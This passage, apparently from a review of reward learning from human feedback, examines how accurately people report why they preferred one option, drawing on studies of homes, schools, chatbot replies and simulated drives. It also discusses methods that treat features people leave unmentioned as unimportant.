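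The guarantees offer less protection than they seem to when a passenger credits lane-keeping every time. They limit the damage from a limited number of exceptions, but this passenger produces a new one with every answer. Waiting for more mentions doesn't help, because every answer cites the same feature. The learners in these proofs are protected because the teacher's labels are mostly right and expose rules built on a bad explanation. A system learning from this passenger has to rely on the passenger's choices to expose such rules.

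### Experts who are right most of the time

Statisticians face a similar problem when they have many possible causes and little data, such as thousands of genetic measurements for a handful of patients. An expert can say which measurements matter. Soare, Ammad-ud-din and Kaski (2016), in *Regression with n→1 by Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, first assumed that the expert knows the exact weight of a feature. Their method replaces the estimate from the data with the expert's figure, so the data can't correct a mistake in it. They also tested simulated experts who made errors.

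Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, built the possibility of error into the model. They assume that many features have a weight of exactly zero, and ask the expert only whether a feature is relevant. The answer is correct with probability π. Suppose a feature has a 30% chance of being relevant before anyone asks:

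| Reliability of the expert (π) | After "relevant" | After "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 2% |

The system combines the expert's answer with the data. If the data had already made a feature 90% likely to be relevant, a "not relevant" from an expert assumed to be right 70% of the time (π = 0.7) would lower that only to 79%. The system next asks about the feature whose answer it expects to change its predictions the most.

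Daee and colleagues tested this by predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews from their words. They started with 100 reviews and 465 words and simulated the expert from reviews they had set aside. Lowering the prediction error from about 1.20 to 1.18 took 25 answers about words when the system chose which words to ask about, and 185 when the words were picked at random. The same improvement took 12 more reviews if the system could choose the most informative ones, or 94 picked at random. Feature answers were therefore useful mainly when the system chose its questions well, and well-chosen reviews were more useful still.

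Ten students and researchers then judged all 824 words in a set of kitchen-appliance reviews as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. Daee and colleagues set π at 0.7 for these participants, down from 0.9 for the simulated expert. Predictions improved for all ten, and faster when the system chose the words. As with Raghavan and colleagues' news stories, though, the answers were about the texts, not the participants' own motives.

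The method would help with the passenger in one respect, because it asks about each word only once and so counts a mistaken belief only once. In the ten-round driving example, the learner treated the answer "lane-keeping" as new evidence each time, although the passenger was probably repeating a single belief. If the learner had counted that answer once and all ten choices in full, the odds would have been about 1.2 million to 1 in favor of the true weights.

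People may also repeat what the system has just told them. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) describes users who see the machine's estimate before giving their own. If the machine shows a 60% chance that a feature is relevant and the user says 80%, part of that 80% comes from the machine. The method divides the user's odds, 4 to 1, by the machine's, 1.5 to 1, which leaves about 2.7 to 1 as the user's own contribution. A user who repeats the 60% contributes nothing. A learning system that displays "I think you care about lane-keeping" before asking for a reason should make the same correction.

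### What checking can't settle

Checking can't separate features that always vary together. If the difference in lane-keeping equals the difference in distance in every pair, the difference in reward depends only on the sum of the two weights, so weights of 0.1 and 0.6 fit exactly as well as 0.6 and 0.1. A simulator can break some of these links by drawing the other car in a different place, but not all of them. A car that moves towards the centre of its lane usually also moves away from the edge of the road, and Basu and colleagues' list includes both as features.

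These checks also test the learner's definition of a feature. If the passenger meant that the car stayed in the right-hand lane, but the compared pairs vary its distance from the lane's centre, a correct answer will look wrong.

Thorough checking can also use up the time that feature answers were supposed to save. In Basu and colleagues' study, each person answered 20 comparisons per method. Checking one feature with ten controlled pairs takes half that many, and checking all seven features takes 70. Running more tests also raises the chance of an error. If six of the features don't matter to the passenger, there is a 29% chance that at least one of them will pass the eight-of-ten test by luck. A correct feature answer is worth at most about three ideal comparisons, so it makes no sense to use ten to check one answer.

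A controlled test is easier to justify when the passenger gives the same reason in most rounds, because one test then bears on all of those answers. The learner can also stop as soon as the passenger has missed three pairs, since a score of eight out of ten is then impossible. Someone choosing at random would see about six pairs on average before the test stopped. The choices also help to fit the weights, though pairs chosen for that purpose would usually teach the learner more.

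People's choices in comparisons can also be wrong, as Wu's experiments with reversed labels illustrate. Random mistakes mostly slow the test down, because the learner needs more pairs to compensate. Errors are worse when the same cause affects both the feature answer and the choices. For example, a passenger who never notices another car will name lane-keeping and also choose by it, so the answer will pass every test.

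## How accurately people report what moved their choices

The more often passengers know why they preferred one drive to another, the more a learner can rely on their explanations instead of their choices. Researchers have tried to find out how often people know their reasons by comparing the weights people say they give to features with the weights that best explain their choices. Results range from close agreement to none, partly because the studies measured different things.

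### Comparing stated and fitted weights

Researchers test this with options that vary in several features, such as simulated drives or homes to rent. A person makes many choices between the options and then says how much each feature mattered. Researchers find the feature weights that best predict the choices, often with a model like Bradley-Terry, and check how closely they match the weights the person reported. The readers in Nisbett and Bellows' study each judged a single applicant, but people in these tests see every feature vary many times and could notice how they react.

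Researchers usually measure the agreement between stated and fitted weights as a correlation, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a feature query. Suppose a passenger's fitted weights are 0.6 for distance, 0.5 for lane-keeping and zero for the other five features. The passenger states 0.5 for distance, 0.6 for lane-keeping and zero for the rest. The correlation is 0.98, yet the passenger has named the wrong feature as the most important. Weights also describe someone's choices in general, while a feature query is about one pair of drives.

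Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed studies in which people judged cases from several pieces of information, known as cues. They reported that people overstate the importance of minor cues, believing they took many things into account when a few cues explain most of their judgements. For example, a passenger might care mostly about distance but say that lane-keeping is equally important.

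Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, continued their 1989 work on whether people can pick out the weights fitted to their own judgments from those fitted to other people's. People often could, which suggests that some of the error in stated weights comes from the difficulty of expressing importance as numbers. A learning system could therefore describe a few weightings in words and ask the user which one fits them best.

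Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) report in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* that correlations between weights measured in different ways typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70 across earlier studies.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues think the older studies misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Many people take shortcuts, and they can describe their choices correctly even when their descriptions don't match the weights from a model that makes this assumption.

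Three studies each had 300 participants. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they made their choices, but didn't mention that they would have to describe this later. In the film study, they also had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

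The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. One was the usual weighted sum, and the others allowed for one or more of three shortcuts: choosing by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. The plain weighted sum was the best model for only 40% of people.

The table shows the average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights.

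| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers who saw the person's choices | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |

Around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, so they could score a perfect 1 just by naming it, but the second row shows that this explains little of the result. The third row matters more for feature answers because it leaves out whether people knew what they ignored, which is the easy part. People choosing homes still did well on it, but people choosing films did much worse.

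Each observer in the last row saw all the choices of one participant and earned more money for describing that participant's weights accurately. The participants were more accurate even without this incentive, so they must have known something about themselves that their choices didn't reveal to an outsider. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible source of this knowledge, but people could also have drawn on memories of past choices, and the difference needn't matter for a learning system.

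Observers still reached 0.63 for homes, so much of what people can report about their weights can also be inferred from their choices. A learner with a hundred choices could fit the weights itself, so stated weights are most useful early on, when it has only a few. They may also help more when choices are hard to interpret. For homes, participants' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films five times as much.

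Morris and colleagues also described the first home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance. So a passenger may know that distance and lane-keeping both mattered, but not whether they traded one off against the other.

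Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this spread is luck, since each person's correlation covers only nine attributes. By the usual approximation, someone whose true correlation was 0.57 could easily score anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.90. The researchers found that none of the traits they tested predicted accuracy, including reasoning ability, experience with similar choices and how insightful people thought they were. A learner therefore has no obvious way to tell in advance whose answers to trust, which is a good reason to check people's answers against their choices.

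### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar test. They asked 202 parents of teenagers to make fourteen choices, each among three high schools. A table gave each school's score on seven attributes, such as graduation rate, average result on a college admissions test and rating by other parents. The parents then rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 and estimated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

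The average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.39 for the importance ratings and 0.54 for the percentages. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because percentages make people compare attributes, while a parent giving importance ratings can give all seven attributes a 9.

Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated which school each parent would have chosen under the stated weights and under the fitted weights. The two predictions differed in 16% of cases, far less than the roughly two thirds expected if they were unrelated. An error rate of 16% is still high for a learner that makes many decisions on someone's behalf.

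Some of the disagreement comes from the test. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated parents who always chose according to the stated weights, fitted weights to those choices, and found an average correlation of only 0.77 between the two sets of weights. Real parents with perfect self-knowledge would probably score somewhat lower because, unlike the simulated ones, they would sometimes choose carelessly. A score of 0.54 is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than to 1. The figure of 16% has no such benchmark, so errors in the fitted weights could account for some of it too.

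Cash and Oppenheimer's correlations also compare people on one attribute at a time, whereas those of Morris and colleagues compare attributes within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer's correlation for graduation rate is high if the parents who say they care most about it are also the ones whose choices depend on it most.

These two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three passengers have fitted weights for distance of 58%, 60% and 62%, and state weights of 60%, 64% and 60%. If they are about as accurate on the other features, each has described their own priorities very well. Yet the correlation between the stated and fitted weights for distance is zero, because the passengers are so alike that their small errors hide the differences between them.

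Which measure matters depends on what information the learning system already has about passengers' preferences. If it has none, a passenger's report that distance matters more than lane-keeping is useful, even if most passengers would say the same. If it already has information about what the average passenger wants, it needs to learn how this passenger differs, and the results for parents are more relevant.

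In another study, Cash and Oppenheimer gave about 800 people an extra attribute for each school, an overall grade from an invented ratings website. Adding the grade didn't improve people's knowledge of their own weights. The grade accounted for 12% to 17% of the fitted weight, depending on the study version, but people reported only 6% to 12%, even though it was on the list in front of them. People may be reluctant to credit a ready-made grade when graduation rates and test scores sound like better reasons.

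### Ratings of chatbot replies

People who compare chatbot replies have to read the text and judge for themselves how factual or creative it is, whereas the homes and schools came with tables of attributes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied such judgements using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important seven attributes of AI responses were to them, including factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness. They then wrote prompts, received up to four replies to each opening prompt from different language models, and rated every reply from 1 to 100. The analysis used 29,347 of these ratings.

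Chen and colleagues measured each attribute in three ways to test whether people who gave it a higher priority also rewarded it more in their ratings. The figures show how many extra rating points went with a typical increase in the attribute when a person's priority for it was one typical step higher. Zero means that stated priorities made no difference.

| Measure of the attribute | Average link with stated priorities |
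|---|---|
| A text measure designed for that attribute | 0.00 |
| Twelve text features, combined to match people's perceptions | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the reply | 0.85 |

Most of the text measures were poor, and relying on them alone would suggest that people had no idea what they wanted. The measure for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual people found a reply. This vocabulary mismatch is probably due to the researchers' definition, since people who say they value factual answers don't mean that they like capitalised words.

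People look more accurate on the third measure. For instance, those who prioritised creativity tended to favour models that other participants found creative. The link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, so it doesn't just reflect a general taste for good models. It is modest on a 100-point scale, though. It also concerns 21 models rather than individual replies, and it is easier to know that you like creative models than to know that creativity decided a particular choice.

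People also gave higher ratings to replies with more of certain features that the survey didn't cover. The next table shows how the rating changed with a typical increase in each feature among replies to the same prompt, after adjusting for which model wrote them.

| Feature of the reply | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.7 |
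| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.6 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Yes, as safety | +0.1 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.1 |

Length had the strongest link to participants' choices. They had no chance to mention it in the survey, so they can't have misreported its influence there. They also may not have valued length for its own sake. They perceived longer replies as more factual and informative, so someone who says "I want informative answers" may be giving an honest reason while judging informativeness partly by length. The study didn't vary length experimentally, so it can't show whether people preferred long replies or something that long replies tend to contain.

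Some participants did mention length in their written comments. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find these remarks and detected requests for longer replies from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%, though the rules missed most indirect requests. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would reward length about six points less, enough to cancel the average preference for longer replies. The link was weaker but still clear when they used only comments from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes had no detectable relationship to how much they rewarded length.

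Requests that people made after rating a conversation had no detectable link with how they had rewarded length in that conversation, which fits less well with the other results. These requests may reflect a person's lasting tastes better than the reason for a particular rating.

After each conversation in PRISM, participants also rated how well their preferred reply had done on each attribute and how important that attribute had been in choosing it. The two ratings agreed fairly well, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 would usually be a perfect match. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the performance ratings, the importance ratings had almost no link with the measured text features (0.01 to 0.03). So people who said they chose a reply because it was factual generally did find it factual. But they answered both questions together, after choosing, and may have wanted to be consistent, so people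 who named the wrong reason could show the same agreement.

The study can't show which individuals were right about what moved their choices. Participants had a median of six conversations, and when Chen and colleagues fitted weights separately to two halves of each person's conversations, the results correlated at only 0.02. Even accurate stated weights would look wrong compared with fitted weights this unreliable. The reasons people gave were far more stable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves, but that doesn't make them accurate, because people can consistently give the same wrong reason.

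Stated priorities were also little use for predicting which replies people preferred. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of new pairs of replies correctly. Adding people's priorities didn't improve accuracy, and one way of adding them lowered it by 0.2 percentage points. Adding written comments from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.1 points, while a better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.1. With so little data per person, a developer would gain more from improving the general model than from asking people to rate seven attributes.

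### Written justifications and eye movements

Developers already have large collections of people's reasons for preferring one chatbot reply to another. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had more than 6,400 annotators compare pairs of replies and justify each preference in one or two sentences, then searched the justifications for keywords. About half contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". About half contained a word linked to coherence, such as "clear" or "repetitive", and 31% contained a word linked to length or detail.

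These counts show the reasons annotators gave, but the instructions had told them to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence, and to let length decide only when the replies were otherwise tied. For programming tasks, the guidelines also asked them to check that the code had enough comments. Words about length and detail were more common in those tasks (38%), probably because of the guidelines, according to Wang and colleagues. An annotator who writes "Response 1 is more accurate" may be reporting what influenced their choice or showing that they followed the instructions.

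The space available also affects the counts, because an annotator who can write only one sentence has to leave something out. Justifications in the team's previous dataset were more than twice as long, and 68% of them mentioned correctness, compared with 49% in this one. The replies and annotators also differed, so length may not explain the whole gap.

The 31% for length is especially hard to interpret because the keywords include "detailed" and "comprehensive" as well as "concise". Someone who praises a detailed answer could mean that it was long or that it was complete. A better test would be to fit weights to the annotators' choices and check whether those who often mention length also respond to it more.

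Recording what people read provides evidence that doesn't depend on their own account. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) did this without eye-tracking equipment by blurring the text so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over it to read it. Each annotator compared ten pairs of replies and then picked a reason, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise", from a short list.

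Annotators went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. They skipped more words towards the end of a reply, especially in ones they rejected, which suggests they often made up their minds partway through. The reasons they picked had no clear link to whether annotators agreed with each other.

Such records can rule out some explanations. If an annotator says a reply was less accurate but never uncovered the sentence containing its only error, that error can't have been the reason. The records are much weaker evidence of what did influence a choice. In one example from de Langis and colleagues, the prompt asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties, and the annotator lingered on a strange remark about using mayonnaise as a weapon. The remark was in the reply they chose, but they may have lingered because it puzzled them and chosen the reply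 in spite of it. People may also reread a reply after deciding, to check their choice.

True eye tracking measures attention more directly but has the same limitation. The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) contains the eye movements of 24 people as they read and evaluated chatbot replies, so researchers can compare how they read chosen and rejected ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a system that records gaze and mouse position about ten times a second. It also tells the language models at random to use bullet points, to test whether the layout changes where people look. Because the instruction is given at random, it must be the cause if people rate the bulleted replies higher on average. Researchers could then check whether those people mention the layout when they explain their ratings.

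### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies that fitted weights to people's choices or ratings.

| | Morris and colleagues | Cash and Oppenheimer (parents) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Table of nine attributes | Table of seven attributes | Replies to read |
| Data per person | 100 choices | 14 choices | Ratings from about 6 conversations |
| Told to watch their own choosing | Yes | No | No |
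| Model | Weighted sum or shortcuts | Sum over all attributes | Weighted sum |
| Stated weights compared | Within each person | Between people | Between people |
| Result | 0.57 to 0.86 | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.00 to 0.85 rating points |

Morris and colleagues presented options in tables, as did Cash and Oppenheimer, so the format can't explain why their results differ. It could explain some of the gap between results for tables and results for chatbot replies. A table gives people the researchers' features, already named and measured, and people can reuse those words to describe their choices. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of what influences them when attributes are less explicit. A passenger who watches two drives has no table, so the high correlations for homes probably overstate how accurately passengers would report what influenced them.

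The number of attributes a person relies on seems to matter less. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute lowered the correlation for homes only from 0.80 to 0.75. Far fewer people relied on a single attribute for films (15%), and accuracy was lower for films, but films differ from homes in other ways. For example, good films tend to have both a good plot and good dialogue, which may make it hard to tell which one decided a choice.

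Morris and colleagues told participants to watch how they made their choices. This could have made their reports much more accurate, though nobody has tested this by leaving the instruction out. A learning system could easily give passengers the same instruction, but it might change their choices, as analysing reasons did in Wilson and Schooler's jam study.

The choice of model can make an accurate report look wrong. Suppose a passenger counts which drive is better on more features and ignores the size of the differences. Drive E scores 6 for lane-keeping, 6 for distance and 1 for alignment with the road. Drive F scores 5, 5 and 10. The passenger picks E because it wins on two features out of three, and truthfully says that all three mattered equally. But a weighted sum with equal weights gives E a total of 13 and F a total of 20, so it predicts the wrong choice. To explain the passenger's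 pick, the model has to satisfy

lane-keeping weight + distance weight > 9 × alignment weight

If the first two weights are 1, the weight for alignment must be below 0.22. The researcher would then conclude that the passenger had greatly overstated the importance of alignment.

Shortcuts are also common outside the studies by Morris and colleagues. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* (Banavar and Bansak, 2026), people made 30 choices between two options in each of three areas: immigrants to admit, Senate candidates and climate policies. When the two options differed on every attribute, a model based only on the most important attribute best described 54% of people, and a weighted sum best described 30%. When some attributes could be the same in both options, the shares were 45% and 40%. Between two thirds and three quarters of people didn't use the same strategy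 in all three areas.

When a passenger decides by one feature, a feature query ("which feature was responsible?") has a clear answer. But Banavar and Bansak's one-attribute choosers move on to their next most important attribute when two options tie on the first. Such a passenger might say "distance" after most pairs and "lane-keeping" when both cars kept the same distance. Both answers would be correct, but a learner designed to find one stable reason could treat them as careless.

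Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number. With 14 choices or six conversations, the fitted weights are much less certain, and errors in them can make people who described themselves correctly seem wrong. The results for schools and chatbots are therefore weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than they first appear. But a lack of data doesn't explain every inaccurate report, since some people did worse than chance even with 100 choices.

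### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nobody has varied these conditions within a single study. Simulated drives would suit such an experiment because a researcher can show the same pair either as video or as a table of scores. It could assign passengers at random to one of eight groups, covering every combination of three conditions:

1. Passengers either watch the drives or read a table of each drive's scores.
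2. The instructions either tell them to pay attention to how they choose or leave this out.
3. The drives differ in either three features or all seven.

Each participant would make 100 choices, then state their weights as percentages and try to pick their own fitted weights out of several sets. Researchers could fit the weighted sum and the shortcuts to the same choices, so they would not need extra groups to test the effect of the model. They could also calculate correlations within each person and between people. If each drive lasts ten seconds, watching all the pairs would take 33 minutes, which is long but manageable.

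If people's reports are accurate with tables but not with video, the results for homes are weak evidence about real passengers. If the instruction explains the difference in accuracy, a learning system can give people that instruction. If measured accuracy depends mostly on the model used to interpret choices, people knew their reasons and researchers misread their choices.

Researchers should add a feature query to each of the last twenty pairs. They could use weights fitted to the first eighty choices to calculate how much each feature contributed to the difference between two drives, then see how often passengers name the largest contributor. This would measure the accuracy of feature answers directly, which none of the studies above did. Asking only at the end keeps the question from influencing the choices used to fit the weights.

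Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment for chatbot replies. Researchers would vary broad attributes and concrete properties separately, and ask people about both before they rate anything. The researchers could then see whether people know more about their taste for length when asked about length directly.

Morris and colleagues suggest another test, in which researchers subtly change how people choose and see whether their reports change to match. For driving, the simulator could show brighter lane markings to half of the passengers. If those passengers' fitted and stated weights for lane-keeping both rise, they have noticed a real change in their own choices. If only the stated weight rises, the markings have changed their explanation but not what they want, and a learner that relied on the explanation would get their preferences wrong.

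## Whether an unmentioned feature is an unimportant one

Even an accurate answer usually leaves something out. The passenger who said "it kept to its lane" didn't mention distance to other cars. When an answer names only one of seven features, the learner can treat the omission of the other six as evidence that they don't matter, or it can infer nothing from the omission.

### Why silence could be informative

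Someone who recommends a mushroom for its colour and shape probably doesn't care much about its weight. Listeners make such inferences all the time, because they expect a helpful speaker to mention whatever is relevant. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning.

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built a learner for a simple game in which a robot collected coloured shapes. A human teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent it chat messages. After each message, the learner lowered its estimate of the value of every colour and shape that the teacher hadn't mentioned. It earned 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for a learner that used only the literal content of the messages and 44.3% for human learners. Some of the gain may have come from another rule, which treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise.

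Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to comparisons. For each pair of options, people report which one they prefer overall, which one they prefer on each feature separately, and which features were important to the decision.

The learner fits its weights by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. For a comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gave to the person's actual choice. If the learner gave that choice a probability of 0.88, the loss is 0.13, and if it gave only 0.20, the loss is 1.61. The answers about single features have a loss of the same form, with the reward from that feature in place of the total reward. The learner then combines the two:

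total loss = (1 − λ) × loss on whole options + λ × loss on single features

The number λ sets how much the answers about single features count, and a value of 0.5 worked best. Peng and colleagues write it as β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.

The learner uses the list of important features to generate new comparisons. It takes the original pair, swaps the two options' values on an unmentioned feature, and keeps the person's preference as the label. If weight doesn't matter, the person should still prefer the same mushroom after the two swap weights. The learner does this for every combination of unmentioned features. When one of six features is mentioned and the options differ on all the others, a single answer yields 31 extra comparisons. With seven driving features, it would yield 63.

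### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tested this with simulated users who never made mistakes. Each mushroom had six features, such as colour, smell and texture, with three possible values each. One, three or all six features affected the reward. The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than a learner given only the choices between mushrooms. Removing either the single-feature answers or the swaps made it somewhat worse. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which makes sense because the method was then right to treat the five unmentioned features as irrelevant.

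A test with real language used descriptions that people had written in a flight-booking game from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022). The language model GPT-4 marked which of eight features, such as price or airline, each description treated as relevant. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than one that used only comparisons.

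Thirty-six people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms, five for each of six reward functions. Twelve only chose between mushrooms, twelve also compared them feature by feature, and twelve did both and described the important features in words. The last group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

People who compared every feature found the task harder and took longer than people who only chose. Those who also wrote descriptions did not, although they had more to do. Peng and colleagues think describing what matters feels more natural than judging every feature. Chance is another plausible explanation, because each group had only twelve people and no one was in more than one group.

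A more serious limitation is that participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Peng and colleagues gave them a reward function, taught them to calculate a tastiness score from it, and asked them to answer accordingly, so they could look up which features mattered. The people who wrote the flight descriptions and the messages in the coloured-shapes game also had a reward function in front of them. None of these experiments could have detected a person who doesn't know their own reasons. They support the narrower claim that people who know exactly what matters will mention enough of it to help a learner.

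### How a swap can teach the wrong lesson

Suppose a person's true reward for a mushroom is its taste minus twice its toxin level. Mushroom A has taste 3 and toxin 0, and mushroom B has taste 1 and toxin 4. Their rewards are 3 and −7, so the person prefers A. Toxin accounts for 8 points of the 10-point difference, but the person explains the preference only by saying that A tastes better.

The learner infers that toxin is irrelevant and swaps the toxin levels. In the comparison it invents, it labels a mushroom with taste 3 and toxin 4 as better than one with taste 1 and toxin 0. Their true rewards are −5 and 1, so the label is wrong.

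Besides adding a wrong label, the swap cancels the good evidence against toxin in the person's real choice. The winner has 2 more taste in both comparisons, but 4 less toxin in the real one and 4 more in the invented one. Because the toxin differences are equal and opposite, the toxin weight that best fits both comparisons is exactly zero, whatever the weight for taste.

Mentioning toxin some of the time does less to fix this than one might expect. Suppose the person sees many pairs with the same differences as A and B, always picks the safer and tastier mushroom, and mentions toxin in only some of them. The learner makes a swap whenever they don't. With the weight for taste fixed at its true value of 1 and the rationality coefficient at 1, the best-fitting weights are:

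| Pairs in which the person mentions toxin | Learned weight for toxin (truth: −2) | Learned reward for taste 3, toxin 4 (truth: −5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 2.6 |
| 90% | −0.34 | 1.7 |
| 99% | −0.73 | 0.1 |

The harmless mushroom with taste 1 always has a reward of 1, so a learner whose teacher forgets toxin one time in ten would still choose the toxic mushroom over it.

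Peng and colleagues' full method offers some protection because it also asks which mushroom's toxin level the person prefers. Suppose the person never lists toxin as important but answers this question correctly. With λ at 0.5 and one weight fitted to all the answers, the best toxin weight moves from 0 to about −0.28, which has the right sign but is too small to make the learner avoid the toxic mushroom. Real data would also include pairs in which the tastier mushroom is the more toxic one. The person would pick the safer mushroom, contradicting the invented comparison, and would probably mention toxin because taste couldn't explain the choice.

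Peng and colleagues considered two versions of the swap. The first gives an unmentioned feature any possible value, which assumes that the feature never matters. They chose the second, more cautious version, which uses only the values in the pair and assumes that the feature didn't matter for this choice. The second version is better when both options have the same value for a feature. If neither mushroom contains any toxin, swapping two zeros changes nothing, whereas the first version would create toxic mushrooms and treat them as just as good.

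But the cautious version doesn't prevent the error above. The toxin levels of 0 and 4 both came from the original pair, so the cautious version still produces the false comparison. Its assumption concerns only this choice, but the learner has a single weight for toxin, so whatever it infers here also applies to every other mushroom.

A swap can distort the learned weight even when its label is right. If the true weight for toxin were −0.1, the mushroom with taste 3 and toxin 4 would beat the harmless one, scoring 2.6 against 1, but the swap would still pull the learned weight towards zero. The error is usually harmless for a feature that matters this little.

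### People don't always say everything relevant

The swap depends on people mentioning every feature that matters. In Lin and colleagues' flight game, players often said just enough to identify one flight. "The cheaper the better" may be all an assistant needs to pick the right flight out of three, but the speaker may also care about the airline. Players also tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights and repeat them in later rounds, but the flights they wanted kept providing new information about all the features, including those they never mentioned.

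Lin and colleagues' learner infers which reward function would have led the speaker both to want this flight and to describe it in these words. It picked the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only what the words revealed about preferences and 52.8% using only the flight they pointed to. A learner given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the rest would score 60.2%.

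In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) showed in simulations that the speaker's purpose affects what a listener can learn. A speaker who wants to help with one choice may mention only what settles it, or even exaggerate, while one with many future choices in mind describes what is generally true. A listener who knows the speaker's purpose can learn about features that went unmentioned. But a listener who wrongly assumes the speaker was thinking of future choices does worse than one who takes the words literally. The listener can avoid most of this risk by treating the speaker's purpose as unknown and inferring it along with the reward.

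Results with a larger set of utterances are another reason for caution about treating unmentioned features as unimportant. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), pragmatic reasoning improved the average reward by 0.42 for 1,203 instructions, such as telling the listener which mushroom to pick. It slightly reduced the reward for 1,569 descriptions of what features are worth, which resemble a feature answer much more than instructions do.

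There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the literal reading when in doubt. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared two possible mistakes: treating someone as a deliberate teacher when they aren't, and failing to notice that they are. They proved that the first mistake is never the better one to make, in three steps:

1. A literal learner is by definition the best match for a person who isn't teaching. Replacing it with a learner that expects teaching can't improve the result.
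2. A person who starts teaching the literal learner does at least as well with it as before.
3. So a teacher with a literal learner does at least as well as a non-teacher with a learner that expects teaching.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Some of them knew that another person would learn from their route. Even from these people, the literal learner inferred the rewards at least as accurately as a learner that assumed they were teaching. One reason may be that about 30% of them behaved more like people who weren't teaching. These were demonstrations, so the result may not fully apply to explanations. But an invented swap makes the learner rely on the riskier assumption whenever a person leaves something out.

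People also forget things they consider important. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list and ticked every item relevant to them. In the first study, they ticked 13.6 items on average but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves. Seventy-one per cent had left out at least one of their own top five.

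In another of the studies, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had listed 7.4.

A list may make people endorse things they wouldn't otherwise care about. Bond and colleagues tested for this by including an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees. The students rated it only 2.9, so they clearly weren't approving everything. However, the ratings show only how important the students said the objectives were, and nobody checked whether the forgotten objectives affected their choices.

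### Indifference or inattention

The same problem arises when people show a robot what to do. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright, but sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther from it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup to control the distance.

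Most learners use one rationality coefficient for a person's behaviour as a whole. Merker and colleagues use a separate one for each feature:

P(movement) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + βₖwₖφₖ)

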